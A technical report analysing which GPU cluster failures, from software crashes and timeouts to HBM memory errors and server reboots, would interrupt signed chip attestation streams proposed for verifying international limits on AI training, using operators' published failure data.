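# Which GPU Cluster Failures Interrupt Signed Chip Attestations

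## How a chip attestation is produced and what counts as a gap

An attestation is a report of a chip's identity and firmware state, signed with a key held in the chip. Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip's own control processors, beneath the operating system. Cloud customers already use attestations to check that a rented GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip used to train most large AI models) is genuine and runs the manufacturer's firmware before they trust it with confidential data. Some researchers propose also using attestations to monitor agreements between governments to limit AI training. Chips covered by an agreement could send attestations at a fixed interval, and if a chip stopped sending them, the other side would have a reason to ask why. The verifier is the party that requests and checks the attestations. The series of attestations expected from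 one chip is its attestation stream, and a gap is one or more expected attestations that never arrive.

Chips in large clusters also stop sending attestations because of ordinary failures. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a language model released in 2024, on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A verifier expecting regular attestations from such a cluster would need to know which interruptions prevent a chip from sending them. Many probably don't. A software bug can stop the whole run while every GPU still has power and can sign, but a failed power supply can cut off attestations from an entire server, which in these clusters usually holds eight GPUs. No operator appears to have published an attestation series from a training run of this size, so anyone sorting the failures has to infer their effects from documents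 on how attestation works and from operators' published failure and recovery data.

Several proposals for verifying AI agreements call for chips to report on themselves, but they differ in what the chip would report. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposes that the chip's firmware occasionally save snapshots of the neural network in its memory for inspectors to retrieve later, which only works if the firmware is the approved version. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, discusses remote attestation and operating licences that a chip would have to renew. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, includes chip-based reporting among the methods it surveys. A plain firmware attestation at a fixed interval is simpler than any of these schemes, but they all rely on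 something like it.

Commercial attestation today normally happens on request, before the work starts. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes it as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, which a remote party checks before trusting the system. Intel's (2026) service for checking NVIDIA GPUs also begins the procedure when a client program requests evidence. A client could repeat the request every ten minutes, and an attestation stream would require little more than that from the chip.

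The nearest commercial product to a continuous stream of attestations is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that NVIDIA (2026) described in a blog post in May. A small program on each server continuously sends data on the GPUs' condition to a cloud service, which can also confirm the GPUs' integrity by attestation. Continuous monitoring is not the same as continuous attestation, and NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide says the attestation feature supports only Blackwell and newer GPUs, so an H100 cluster like Meta's would get only the monitoring. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA will require non-US neoclouds (companies that rent out GPU capacity) to install the service, and that it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) dates the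 announcement to 30 November 2026. The requirement is for export control, so the tool is used to check each chip's location and identity.

### One attestation from request to result

NVIDIA has documented its attestation procedure for the H100 in some detail. Intel's service uses the same software for the H100 and the newer B200.

The procedure starts with a nonce, a random number that the report must contain. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes a workflow in which NVIDIA's attestation software generates a nonce of at least 128 bits. A number that long can't be guessed, so nobody can prepare a signed report in advance. Under an AI agreement, the verifier would have to supply the nonce, because an operator who chose the numbers could collect the signatures at any time.

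The nonce then goes to the GPU. A developer describes the route in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. A management library on the server passes the request to the GPU driver, the part of the operating system that communicates with the GPU. The driver requests signed measurements from the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small control processor on the GPU, separate from the units that do the arithmetic of training. Intel adds that the driver has to be running on the same server as the GPU, which matters a good deal for gaps.

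A measurement is a cryptographic hash of firmware or configuration, a short fingerprint that changes if the input changes. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an outside analysis of the system, counts 64 measurement records in a report. They cover the firmware stored on the GPU board, the chip's fuses and the firmware that the driver loads at start-up, but not the driver itself. The developer who opened the forum thread had compiled and loaded a modified driver module, and was surprised that verification passed. Firmware hashes also do not identify the program that the GPU is running, so an attestation cannot distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

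Nertney also writes that the H100's hardware blocks changes to loaded firmware until the next reset. A report therefore describes the chip's state since it last reset. A chip that stops reporting for an hour without resetting has the same firmware at the end as at the start. If it resets during that hour, somebody could have loaded a different NVIDIA-signed version, used it, and restored the original before the reports resumed.

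During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private identity key into each H100's fuses and destroys all other copies. The GPU signs reports with a second key, the attestation key, rather than the identity key. It derives the attestation key at each full reset from its fused secret and the measurements of its firmware. The derivation is deterministic, so a chip that resets with the same firmware should derive the same attestation key as before.

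Sources disagree about which processor on the GPU signs the report. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* attributes the signing to a security processor called SEC2, based on NVIDIA's patents, but notes that an NVIDIA talk assigned it to a different unit and that the exact details are unclear. In another forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing*, an NVIDIA engineer says the GSP both handles the messages and does the signing. The disagreement may not matter much for gaps, because in both accounts the driver's request goes to the GSP, and if the GSP hangs, no report comes out by that route.

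The verifier next checks that the attestation key belongs to a genuine GPU. It follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key's certificate, through the chip identity's certificate, to NVIDIA's root certificate. The GPU supplies the certificates for its two keys, and the driver supplies the rest. Because a compromised driver could supply forgeries, the verifier discards the root certificate it received and uses its own copy. It also asks an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. A log from a real H100, which a user posted in the thread *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100*, shows these two checks in this order, followed by a comparison of the nonce in the report with the one the verifier issued.

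Last, the verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, fetches NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, and compares them with the measurements. NVIDIA's cloud service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, runs all these checks and returns a signed token with the result.

A failed attestation is a report that arrives but does not pass verification, so it does not count as a gap. In Nertney's workflow, a report can fail because a certificate has been revoked, a signature is invalid, or no reference values are on file for the driver version in the report. If an operator installed a new driver before NVIDIA had published its reference values, every updated chip in the cluster could presumably fail attestation, even though all of them were healthy and still sending reports.

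### The links that must all work

For a report to arrive on time, each of these has to work when the report falls due:

- power to the GPU, and to whatever carries the report onward
- the GPU's signing firmware and the control processors that run it
- a path from the GPU to the server's main processor or to its management controller
- the reporting software that fetches the report and sends it off
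- a network between the server and the outside
- the verifier, including the servers that supply reference values and certificate status.

The documented procedure does not need the training program, so a job interruption (an event that stops a training run) produces a gap only if the same fault also breaks one of the six links.

A fault at the verifier's end differs from the others because it starts a gap at the same time for every chip that reports through the service. Intel warns that its own service issues no token when NVIDIA's attestation service is unavailable, and that the nonce can expire during a long delay. Intel can run the verification step locally, but it still depends on NVIDIA for reference values and revocation status. The verifier should easily recognise these gaps, since it knows when its own service was down.

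The reporting software can also let one GPU's fault interrupt attestations from other GPUs. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request, enough for an eight-GPU server, and in one version of its client, a single GPU of an unsupported model causes an error for the whole set. If a client treated a dead GPU the same way, one fault would cause eight gaps. The rest of this analysis assumes that the reporting software queries each GPU separately.

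### Three reference designs

The number of chips whose reports a failure interrupts depends on which links the reporting system uses. This report assesses each failure type below against three reference designs. These designs are assumptions, and nobody is known to run any of them on a large training cluster.

Design A is in-band and live, and it runs the commercial attestation procedure on a timer. At each interval, the verifier sends a fresh nonce, a program in the server's operating system fetches the report through the GPU driver, and the server sends the report over its ordinary network.

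Design B is out-of-band and live. The verifier again sends a fresh nonce, but the request goes to the baseboard management controller (BMC) without involving the operating system. The BMC is a small separate computer on the server board, with its own network port, that operators use for remote control.

In Design C, the chip signs a report at each interval without waiting for a request, writes it to permanent memory on the GPU board, and sends it when a path is next available. Instead of a nonce, each report contains a clock reading and a counter that only goes up.

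| Link | A: in-band, live | B: out-of-band, live | C: stored, sent later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to the GPU | needed on time | needed on time | needed on time |
| Signing firmware | needed on time | needed on time | needed on time |
| Path out of the GPU | GPU's link to the server, driver, operating system | management wiring and BMC | any path, later |
| Reporting software | program on the server | BMC firmware | any, later |
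| Network | server's ordinary network | management network | any, later |
| Verifier | needed on time | needed on time | later |

Design C is deliberately lenient. Apart from destruction of the memory, only a loss of power or a fault in the chip's signing parts leaves a permanent gap. The design therefore distinguishes failures that prevent signing from those that only prevent delivery of the report. It would require new firmware, because in NVIDIA's published workflow the chip produces a report only in response to a request.

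Under designs A and B, a chip cannot fill in missed attestations after an outage. The chip cannot sign a nonce before the verifier issues it, so a signed report proves the chip's state only at some moment between the nonce being issued and the report being received. When the answer takes a few seconds, that is close to proof of the chip's state when the nonce was issued. If a chip has no power at 14:00 and returns at 14:30, it can still produce a valid signature on the 14:00 nonce, but that signature shows only its state at 14:30 and leaves the previous half hour unattested. A late answer from a chip that had power throughout leaves the same kind of gap, because the operator could have run other firmware and restored the approved version before the chip signed.

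Under design C, a stored report has the upper limit *b*, but the verifier sets no lower limit. The verifier has to trust the clock and the counter, and therefore the firmware that keeps them. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the parties trust the chip. The need for this trust makes no difference when sorting accidental failures.

### Whether a GPU answers through the management controller

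Design B rests on a capability that NVIDIA's documents show clearly for network hardware and only in part for GPUs. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* covers the switch trays of GB200 systems, the units that connect the GPUs to one another. A caller logs in to the BMC over a dedicated Ethernet port, names a component and supplies a nonce. The BMC gathers the signed measurements and holds them for download. The components on offer are the BMC itself, the tray's main processor, a programmable chip and two switch chips. (A second interface on the same trays makes the nonce optional and has the BMC invent one if the caller leaves it out. An outside verifier should not accept that, for the reason just given.)

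NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes a nearly identical procedure for BlueField network cards, with a new 32-byte nonce for each request. The card's management controller also logs each incoming request. After a gap, this log could help distinguish a request that never reached the server from one that went unanswered. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* adds the ConnectX-7, -8 and -9 network cards and the NVLink6 switch chip to the list of devices with this kind of attestation.

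No GPU appears in these lists, but that is only weak evidence against the idea because all three documents are about networking products. The evidence for it comes from the NVIDIA engineer in the forum thread about SEC2. Some GPU boards carry a separate security chip, the external root of trust, which guards the board's flash memory. According to the engineer, this chip provides out-of-band attestation "of itself and the FLASH contents". Unlike the GPU's own report, this attestation leaves out the firmware that the driver loads later. It also comes from that chip rather than the GPU, so in principle it could keep arriving after the GPU had failed, which makes it a very poor sign that the GPU is still working.

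Design B assumes the stronger version, in which the GPU sends its own full report out through the BMC. Whether current NVIDIA GPUs can do this is unconfirmed, so conclusions about design B are less certain than those about design A.

### Xid codes and the four recovery steps

Operators describe GPU faults largely by Xid code, the number that the NVIDIA driver logs for a type of GPU error. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* gives the example of Xid 79, which the driver logs with the GPU's address and the words "GPU has fallen off the bus". The catalogue pairs codes with actions, such as restarting the application or resetting the GPU. Some entries refer to another code, Xid 154, which reports the recovery action to take.

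Xid codes help predict which links of the attestation chain a fault breaks, but they are much less useful as evidence in a dispute. The driver writes them, so a server that loses power abruptly may log nothing about the event. The log is also the operator's own unsigned record, so a verifier who is given an Xid line to explain a gap has to trust the operator that it is accurate.

Recovery from a fault takes one of four steps, some more disruptive than others. NVIDIA's catalogue lists the two least disruptive, and the other two are the options left if those fail.

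1. Restart the program. The GPU keeps its power and its firmware keeps running, so the attestation stream should continue.
2. Reset the GPU. One GPU restarts and clears its state, including any secure session, while the server and the other GPUs keep running.
3. Reboot the server. The operating system goes down, and under design A all of the server's GPUs fall silent together.
4. Repair or replace the hardware. The chip is silent until a technician has finished. A replacement GPU has a different identity key in its fuses, so its reports begin a new stream and the old one never resumes.

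An operator's response to a fault often affects the gap more than the fault itself. A GPU with a memory error may still be able to sign, but if the operator reboots the server to clear the error, eight streams stop under design A.

### How many reports an outage costs

Let *T* be the interval between reports and *D* the length of an outage, measured from when the attestation path breaks until it works again. *D* differs from the training run's downtime, which operators usually publish. A software fault can stop a run for an hour without breaking the attestation path. After training resumes, a GPU that the operator has swapped out of the job can go without reporting for days.

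If the outage starts at a time unrelated to the reporting schedule, the chip misses *D/T* reports on average. The actual number missed is *D/T* rounded down or up. When *D* is shorter than *T*, the chip misses either one report or none, and the chance of missing one is *D/T*.

If each chip must send a report every 10 minutes, a 4-minute outage has a 40% chance of causing one missed report and a 60% chance of not showing up in the reports at all. A 25-minute outage causes two or three missed reports, with equal probability. Each chip must send 144 reports a day, and a cluster of 16,384 GPUs must send about 2.4 million.

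When a whole server goes down, the timing of its chips' reports changes the pattern of the gaps but not their average number. Suppose that eight GPUs each report every ten minutes and lose their path for 4 minutes. If all eight report at the same moment, there is a 40% chance that all eight reports go missing and a 60% chance that none do. If their reports are evenly spaced, one every 75 seconds, three or four always go missing. The average is 3.2 in both cases. The verifier detects every such outage when the reports are staggered. It misses 60% of them when the reports are simultaneous, but eight reports missing together are a much clearer sign of a server fault.

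Retries reduce the number of missed reports. If the verifier accepts an answer up to *w* minutes after it sent the nonce, and the reporting software keeps trying, the chip misses a report only when the outage covers that whole window. For outages longer than *w*, the average loss falls to (*D* − *w*)/*T*. With a 2-minute allowance, the 4-minute outage causes a gap 20% of the time instead of 40%. The allowance also makes the proof less precise, since each report now shows the chip's state only to within two minutes.

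All of this applies to accidental outages. An operator who chooses when to reset a chip can start right after one report and finish before the next, so a nine-minute outage never causes a missed report when reports are due every 10 minutes. A verifier could counter this by sending its nonces at random moments. If it sent one every 10 minutes on average, it would catch a nine-minute outage about 59% of the time, however carefully the operator timed it.

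## Software crashes, slow servers and silent errors

A training program can crash, stall or produce wrong numbers without breaking any link in the attestation chain. NVIDIA supplies its attestation tool as a separate command, which an operator can run whether or not a training job is running on the server. The failures in this section should therefore cause no gap in attestations, with a few exceptions, most of which depend on where the operator installs the reporting software. All of this is inference from how attestation works.

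### Crashes, timeouts and storage stalls

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) counts incidents across 778,135 training jobs over three months. The largest category, with 19,968 incidents, was the CUDA error, a general label for errors in programs that use NVIDIA GPUs. In another 9,582 incidents, engineers had stopped a working job to change its code or data.

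When a bug kills a training program, the operating system ends its processes and frees their memory. Every component needed for attestation keeps working, so a report due a minute later should arrive as usual.

However, a crash that looks like a software error can come from an infrastructure fault. Among jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues traced 62 illegal memory accesses in one month. User code caused 41 of them, and infrastructure faults such as broken GPU memory caused the other 21, about a third. Some of those infrastructure faults could cause a gap.

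A communication timeout freezes the whole training job, but the waiting GPUs can still sign reports. GPUs exchange results many times per step, and if one fails to join an exchange, the others wait for it. According to Wan and colleagues, a frozen job writes nothing to its logs until a timer runs out after 30 or 60 minutes. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 61 such timeouts in a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with 48 interruptions from software bugs. If reports are due every ten minutes, each waiting GPU should deliver nine of them during a 90-minute freeze.

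The chip that caused the freeze may be unable to sign. ByteDance traced 21 of 26 freezes to infrastructure and five to user code. Even when infrastructure is at fault, the parts that sign may still work. In one case, the freeze came from two machines with defective arithmetic cores, which the control processor doesn't use to sign.

The operator's response is more likely to cause a gap. To save time, ByteDance removes a whole group of machines that work together, such as eight machines (64 GPUs) in a 9,600-GPU job, although usually only one or two are faulty. The removed GPUs can keep reporting while engineers test them. If the operator switched them off or reinstalled their software, one freeze would interrupt 64 attestation streams, most of them from healthy chips.

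Storage failures also stop jobs, because training reads its data from shared storage and saves checkpoints (copies of the model's state) there. Wan and colleagues counted 1,176 failures to connect a file system and 1,104 errors in one storage service. NVIDIA describes how one job can overload a storage server and slow down others. Attestation doesn't need that storage, but the reporting program could freeze too if someone has installed it on the shared file system.

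### Slow servers

A single slow server delays the whole job because every GPU waits for the slowest one. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a 504-GPU cluster, cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of the jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow workers, and the average delay was about 35%. In the 504-GPU cluster, operators repeatedly excluded the same two servers because training ran slowly on them. Slow servers may not log an error code.

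Heat is one cause of slow servers. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's system for finding them. Of the four GPUs for which it gives temperatures and clock speeds, the one at 50°C ran at 1.93 GHz and the one at 77°C ran at 1.38 GHz, because the hardware lowers its clock speed to prevent damage. Even if the control processor slowed by the same proportion, a signature that normally takes a second or two would still arrive well before the next report was due.

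Amazon's monitoring data is some indirect evidence that the in-band path still works on slow servers. Amazon's software collects each GPU's temperature, clock speed and power draw every 30 to 60 seconds, including on these servers, partly through NVIDIA's monitoring tools. Those tools reach the GPU through the driver, as an in-band attestation would.

A gap in reports can begin when the operator acts on a slow server. If a server slows training by about 10%, Amazon leaves it in the job until the next checkpoint. At 20% or more, Amazon's system immediately restarts the job with a replacement and takes the slow server out of service. The removed server then runs performance tests, which require its GPUs to be on, so its reports should continue. They would stop if the server failed the tests and went for repair or had its software reinstalled. Some healthy servers also go through this process,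 since Amazon's classification wrongly flagged 124 of 1,000 good samples.

### Silent data corruption

In silent data corruption, a hardware fault produces a wrong result and no error signal. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes permanent defects that never trigger a failure but slightly alter the numbers the model learns from. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that silent data corruption could affect training every one to two weeks. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions in Llama 3 training to it, which would be about six of the 419. Both figures cover only events that somebody noticed or estimated, so the true rate could be higher.

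Attestation can't detect this kind of fault, because a defective multiplier in the arithmetic units doesn't change the firmware. The chip keeps sending valid reports while it corrupts the training run. If the corruption hit the signing calculation itself, the chip would almost certainly send a report that failed attestation rather than miss one.

Finding the faulty server can take a long time. In the 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption to seven servers. In one case, 32 adjacent parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. Engineers now run the same fully repeatable training exercise on each suspect server and look for one that gives a different answer. ByteDance needed similar tests because NVIDIA's diagnostic tool detected only 70% of these faults in its clusters. Suspect servers stay on during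 these tests and can report, so any gap in their attestations starts only when someone removes the hardware, possibly days after the first wrong number.

### Eighteen weeks of crashes in NVIDIA's Dynamo cluster

The best available count of failures that leave the GPU intact comes from *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a cluster that served models to users with Dynamo, NVIDIA's model-serving software. The cluster had 783 B200 GPUs and 135 RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, and ran about 150 copies of various models at a time, each on eight GPUs or fewer.

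Over 18 weeks the serving programs restarted 5,762 times, about 46 times a day, with a median recovery time of 3.5 minutes. The researchers classed 4,443 of these restarts (77%) as leaving the GPU and its memory intact, and the median recovery time for those was about four minutes. The only confirmed failures that required a GPU reset were two GPU hangs and one contained memory error (one confined to a single program). These three are not included in the 5,762 because the affected programs did not restart in place.

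A restart counted as intact if the program came back on the same GPUs, the server lost no usable GPU in the meantime, and no GPU on that server had reported a serious Xid code that week. The other 1,319 restarts are ambiguous, but their GPUs had not necessarily failed. For 506 of them, the monitoring data doesn't show which server was involved. Another 810 happened on servers with a serious code in the same week. Given those 810 restarts, the count of three confirmed episodes may be too low, but the data shows only the latest code on each GPU and can't link it to a particular restart.

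Most of the program failures produced no Xid code. The study also lists codes for errors that require only a program restart. For example, Xid 31 usually means that a program tried to use an invalid memory address. Xid 43 means that the driver ended a program's work after a software fault, while the GPU stayed healthy.

The study did not record attestations. Its test is in one way stricter than attestation requires, since a GPU whose memory survived has not reset and should still have the same firmware and attestation key. But the test doesn't show that the driver would have answered an attestation request throughout those four minutes.

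These were inference workloads (running finished models), so the results apply only partly to training. The mechanism should be the same, because a crashed training program, like a crashed serving program, doesn't change the chip's firmware. The proportions probably differ, because GPU failures were much rarer in this cluster than in a large training run. Three GPU failures in 18 weeks is about one per 39,000 GPU-days. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes 58.7% of unexpected training interruptions to GPU issues, or roughly one per 3,600 GPU-days. The two categories don't match exactly and the chips differ, but a tenfold difference is too large to ignore. Each model in the Dynamo cluster also ran on a single server, and Saereesitthipitak and colleagues warn that larger deployments may have a higher share of failures that invalidate the GPU's state.

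### When a software failure does cause a gap

The most likely exception is a reporting program that stops when the job crashes. NVIDIA installs its Fleet Intelligence agent on the server, outside any job, so it should keep running when a job crashes. But an older version of NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* places the attestation software inside the customer's virtual machine, where it runs before the workload starts. ByteDance's monitoring agent also runs inside each training job's container (the isolated environment that holds a program and its files). An operator who added attestation to such an agent would lose reports whenever the container stopped.

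In the Dynamo figures, 4,443 restarts took up 2,375 GPU-hours. If attestation had stopped for all of that time, with reports due every ten minutes, the cluster would have missed about 14,000 of its 16.7 million reports.

The same mistake would produce a much more alarming pattern in a large training job. Wan and colleagues measured how long a code update takes on 16,384 GPUs. Tearing down every container and rescheduling the job takes 768 seconds, or nearly 13 minutes. If the reporting program ran inside the containers, such an update would make every chip in the cluster miss one or two reports at the same time. ByteDance's faster method keeps the containers and takes 65 seconds.

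A second exception is a hang of the whole machine. Salpekar and colleagues mention operating-system lockups that a reboot usually fixed. Under design A, all eight GPUs send no attestations from the lockup until the reboot finishes. Design B might keep working, since the management controller is a separate computer.

The driver can also interrupt attestation. NVIDIA explains that on Linux servers without a display, the driver shuts a GPU down when the last program using it exits and initialises it again when the next one starts. A crash of the training program could trigger this shutdown. The attestation request should restart the GPU, so the likely result is a short delay. An operator can avoid the delay by running a small background program, described in NVIDIA's *Persistence Daemon*, that keeps the GPU in use. Removing the driver, for instance to install a new version, is more serious because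 it breaks the in-band path for every GPU on the server until the driver is back. It also ends any secure session with a GPU.

### Job downtime and chip silence

Published downtime figures are a poor guide to how long chips stopped sending attestations. NVIDIA, for example, defines downtime as all unproductive time from the model builder's point of view. That includes time spent saving checkpoints, when nothing has failed, and time spent on work lost since the last checkpoint, when the GPUs were busy.

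The difference grows with the size of the job. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and need 10 minutes to recover each time, so it would train for only 44% of the time. Most of the chips could still sign attestations during the other 56%, because a typical failure involves one server and leaves more than 99.9% of the GPUs with power and a working driver.

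| Event | Time lost or spent searching | Expected silence per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Serving program crashes (Saereesitthipitak and colleagues) | about 4 minutes (median) | none |
| Communication freeze, diagnosed by hand (Wan and colleagues) | over 1.5 hours | none, unless the fault that caused it also breaks the chain |
| Performance test of a slow server (Liu and colleagues) | 1–2 hours | none during the test |
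| Stress tests to find silent corruption (Wan and colleagues) | over 8 hours | none until removal or repair |

### What the verifier would see

A verifier who receives only attestations would see nothing unusual in any of these cases. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes results about versions, measurements and the nonce, not how busy the chip is.

To notice the failure, the verifier would need separate monitoring data, such as the utilisation figures in NVIDIA's fleet management service. After a crash, utilisation would fall across the job and recover when training restarted, while the reports kept arriving. A communication freeze may be harder to spot from utilisation alone. ByteDance's system checks for ten minutes without traffic on the training network, or for low activity in the GPU's matrix-arithmetic units. Some slow servers show normal utilisation too, and Liu and colleagues noticed them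 because they drew 10–15% less power than the cluster's average. Silent corruption might not show up in any of this data until the operator went back to an earlier checkpoint.

An operator therefore can't explain a gap just by showing that the training job crashed. The verifier should ask what happened to the server or the reporting program at the same time. If the operator says the reporting program ran inside the job's container, the verifier can check whether earlier code updates left similar gaps, as they should have.

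## GPU memory errors

A GPU can usually still sign attestations after a memory error. Any gap in attestations normally comes from the repair, which often requires a reset and sometimes a new chip. The gaps given here are inferred from NVIDIA's repair instructions and operators' failure data.

Most of a data-centre GPU's memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in stacks of chips next to the processor. A smaller, faster kind called SRAM sits on the processor itself. Memory is a common point of failure. Meta attributed 72 of its Llama 3 interruptions to HBM3 and 19 to SRAM. *From Detection to Recovery* reproduces figures from ByteDance clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, where memory errors were the largest category of failures, at 38.9%.

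### From corrected bits to a replacement GPU

The GPU stores check bits alongside its data as an error-correcting code (ECC). If a single bit flips, the GPU corrects it and the program keeps running, so there is no gap in the attestations. *Understanding GPU HBM Memory Health and Row Remapping*, a customer guide from the cloud company Crusoe, treats these errors as an early sign that a memory cell may fail. If they become frequent, the driver logs Xid 92, for which NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage* recommends running diagnostics.

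If two bits flip together, the GPU can detect the error but can't correct it. The driver logs Xid 48, and the program that used the bad data usually crashes. Since the A100, NVIDIA's GPUs have been designed to limit the damage to that program. According to NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors*, the driver ends the affected program and marks the faulty page of memory as unusable. If this works, the error counts as contained, and the driver logs Xid 94. Other programs keep running and new ones can start without a reset, so attestation requests should still get through.

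Every memory bank has spare rows, and the GPU can later make a permanent repair by substituting one for a damaged row. The driver logs Xid 63 when it records this remapping. According to NVIDIA's *Row Remapping*, the change takes effect only at the next GPU reset and then lasts for the life of the GPU. The chip can't report during the reset, but it misses at most one report if the reset is shorter than the reporting interval.

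When containment fails, the driver logs Xid 95. The error may have affected every program on the GPU, so NVIDIA recommends rebooting the server immediately, which interrupts all eight streams under design A. If the operator has partitioned the GPU into several smaller virtual ones, a reset is enough once the other partitions have finished their work. Xid 140 is a related fault in which the error prevents the driver from marking the bad page or recording a remapping. NVIDIA's *XID Errors* (2024) recommends a GPU reset for it.

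One faulty cell can produce several of these codes. Xid 48 records that the GPU detected the error, Xid 94 or 95 records whether the GPU contained it, and Xid 63 or 64 records whether the remapping succeeded. Counting each line in the driver's log as a separate error would therefore overestimate the number of errors.

The spare rows can eventually run out. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, which sets the conditions for returning a GPU, lists three cases in which remapping fails: the bank already has eight remapped rows, the faulty row has itself been remapped before, or the GPU has reached 512 remappings in total. The GPU then sets a failure flag. If NVIDIA's diagnostic tool confirms the flag, the GPU qualifies for replacement, which would end the old chip's attestation stream.

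| Fault | Usual Xid code | Recovery step | Gap under design A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected single-bit error | none, or 92 if frequent | none, or diagnostics | none from the error itself |
| Contained error | 94, often with 63 | restart the program, reset the GPU later | none at first, then a short one at the reset |
| Double-bit error with a remapping recorded | 48, then 63 | let other work finish, then reset the GPU | short, at the reset |
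| Error that interrupts the driver's handling | 140 | reset the GPU | short |
| Uncontained error | 95 | reboot the server | all GPUs on the server until the reboot ends |
| Failed remapping | 64 | reboot the server, replace the GPU if diagnostics confirm the fault | all GPUs during the reboot, then a long gap for the replaced chip |

### How long the chips stop reporting

The most detailed field data on H100 memory errors comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports 24 uncorrectable memory errors on Delta's 608 H100s over 146 days. Seventeen were double-bit errors, and seven were repeated single-bit errors at the same location, which the driver treats as uncorrectable.

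That is about one error per 89,000 GPU-hours. At the same rate, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would have one every 5.4 hours, or more than four a day. Meta's 72 HBM3 interruptions in 54 days come to about 1.3 a day. The figures measure slightly different things, because Meta counted interruptions rather than errors. The Delta rate is also based on only 24 events. Even so, a verifier could reasonably expect one to five memory-related resets a day in a cluster of that size. If an operator blamed memory errors for fifty resets a day, the verifier should ask for more evidence.

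One double-bit error on Delta took 19 hours to resolve. The user's job failed, and the server accepted no new jobs until staff had drained it (let its remaining work finish) and reset the GPU. A chip unable to report for all 19 hours would have missed 114 reports at ten-minute intervals. But a GPU on a draining server still has power and a working driver, so if draining took most of that time, the chip may have missed only a report or two.

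A large training job would probably recover faster because it normally occupies the whole server. Once it crashes, the operator has no other jobs to drain and can reset the GPU immediately.

Delta's overall downtime also gives a rough upper limit on the average number of missed reports. Cui and colleagues found that Delta's H100 servers were available about 99.3% of the time, so they were down for roughly ten minutes a day. Even if no chip had sent reports while its server was down, each would have missed about one of its 144 daily reports on average.

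The reporting gap can last longer than the reset itself or affect more GPUs than the one being reset. NVIDIA warns that no program, including monitoring programs, can be using a GPU when the operator resets it. A reporting program that kept the GPU open would have to release it first, so the gap would start slightly before the reset. Cloud companies use virtual machines to rent out servers, and on H100 servers, a customer can reset a GPU from inside the virtual machine only if the host allows it. Otherwise the customer has to restart the whole virtual machine, and under design A all of its GPUs stop reporting together.

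The verifier could get advance notice of some of these gaps. According to NVIDIA's *Error Recovery and Response Flags*, the GPU sets a flag when a remapping is waiting for a reset. Out-of-band tools can read this flag, so an operator could forward it to the verifier before scheduling the reset. The verifier would have to trust the operator's report at the time, but remappings are permanent, so an inspector with access to the chip could later check that it had a remapped row.

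Replacement may be a bigger problem for the H100 than for the A100. On Delta, remapping failed in eight of the 24 H100 errors and none of the 34 A100 errors. Delta's staff replace GPUs that repeatedly log remapping failures, but the eight failures may have come from fewer than eight GPUs. Cui and colleagues suspect that the recovery mechanisms haven't kept up with the H100's larger memory. They still report that the mechanisms handled 92% of H100 errors, so at least one other protection sometimes worked when remapping failed.

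There is still little data on these newer chips. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) covers 67.8 million GPU-hours on A100s, about 32 times as many as the Delta study has for the H100. For the B200, the 504-GPU cluster had two contained errors in 55 days, and the Dynamo cluster, which also includes other GPUs, had one in 18 weeks. These counts are far too small to show whether the B200's memory is more reliable.

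### Whether Xid 94 requires a reset

Operators of these two clusters treat Xid 94 differently. *From Detection to Recovery*, which covers the 504-GPU cluster, lists it among the errors that need only a program restart. The cluster's software retries the job automatically and doesn't exclude the server. The median interval between automatic retries, across all types of failure, was 11 minutes. The GPU could keep sending attestations throughout that interval.

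Saereesitthipitak and colleagues at NVIDIA instead prescribe a GPU reset after Xid 94, as the Dynamo cluster's operators did in their one case. The NVIDIA team's reason is specific to its system, which speeds up recovery by letting a new program reuse the model weights that a crashed program left in GPU memory. After an uncorrectable error, the team no longer trusts those weights. A training job that reloads its state from a checkpoint doesn't depend on them, so its operator has less reason to reset the GPU immediately.

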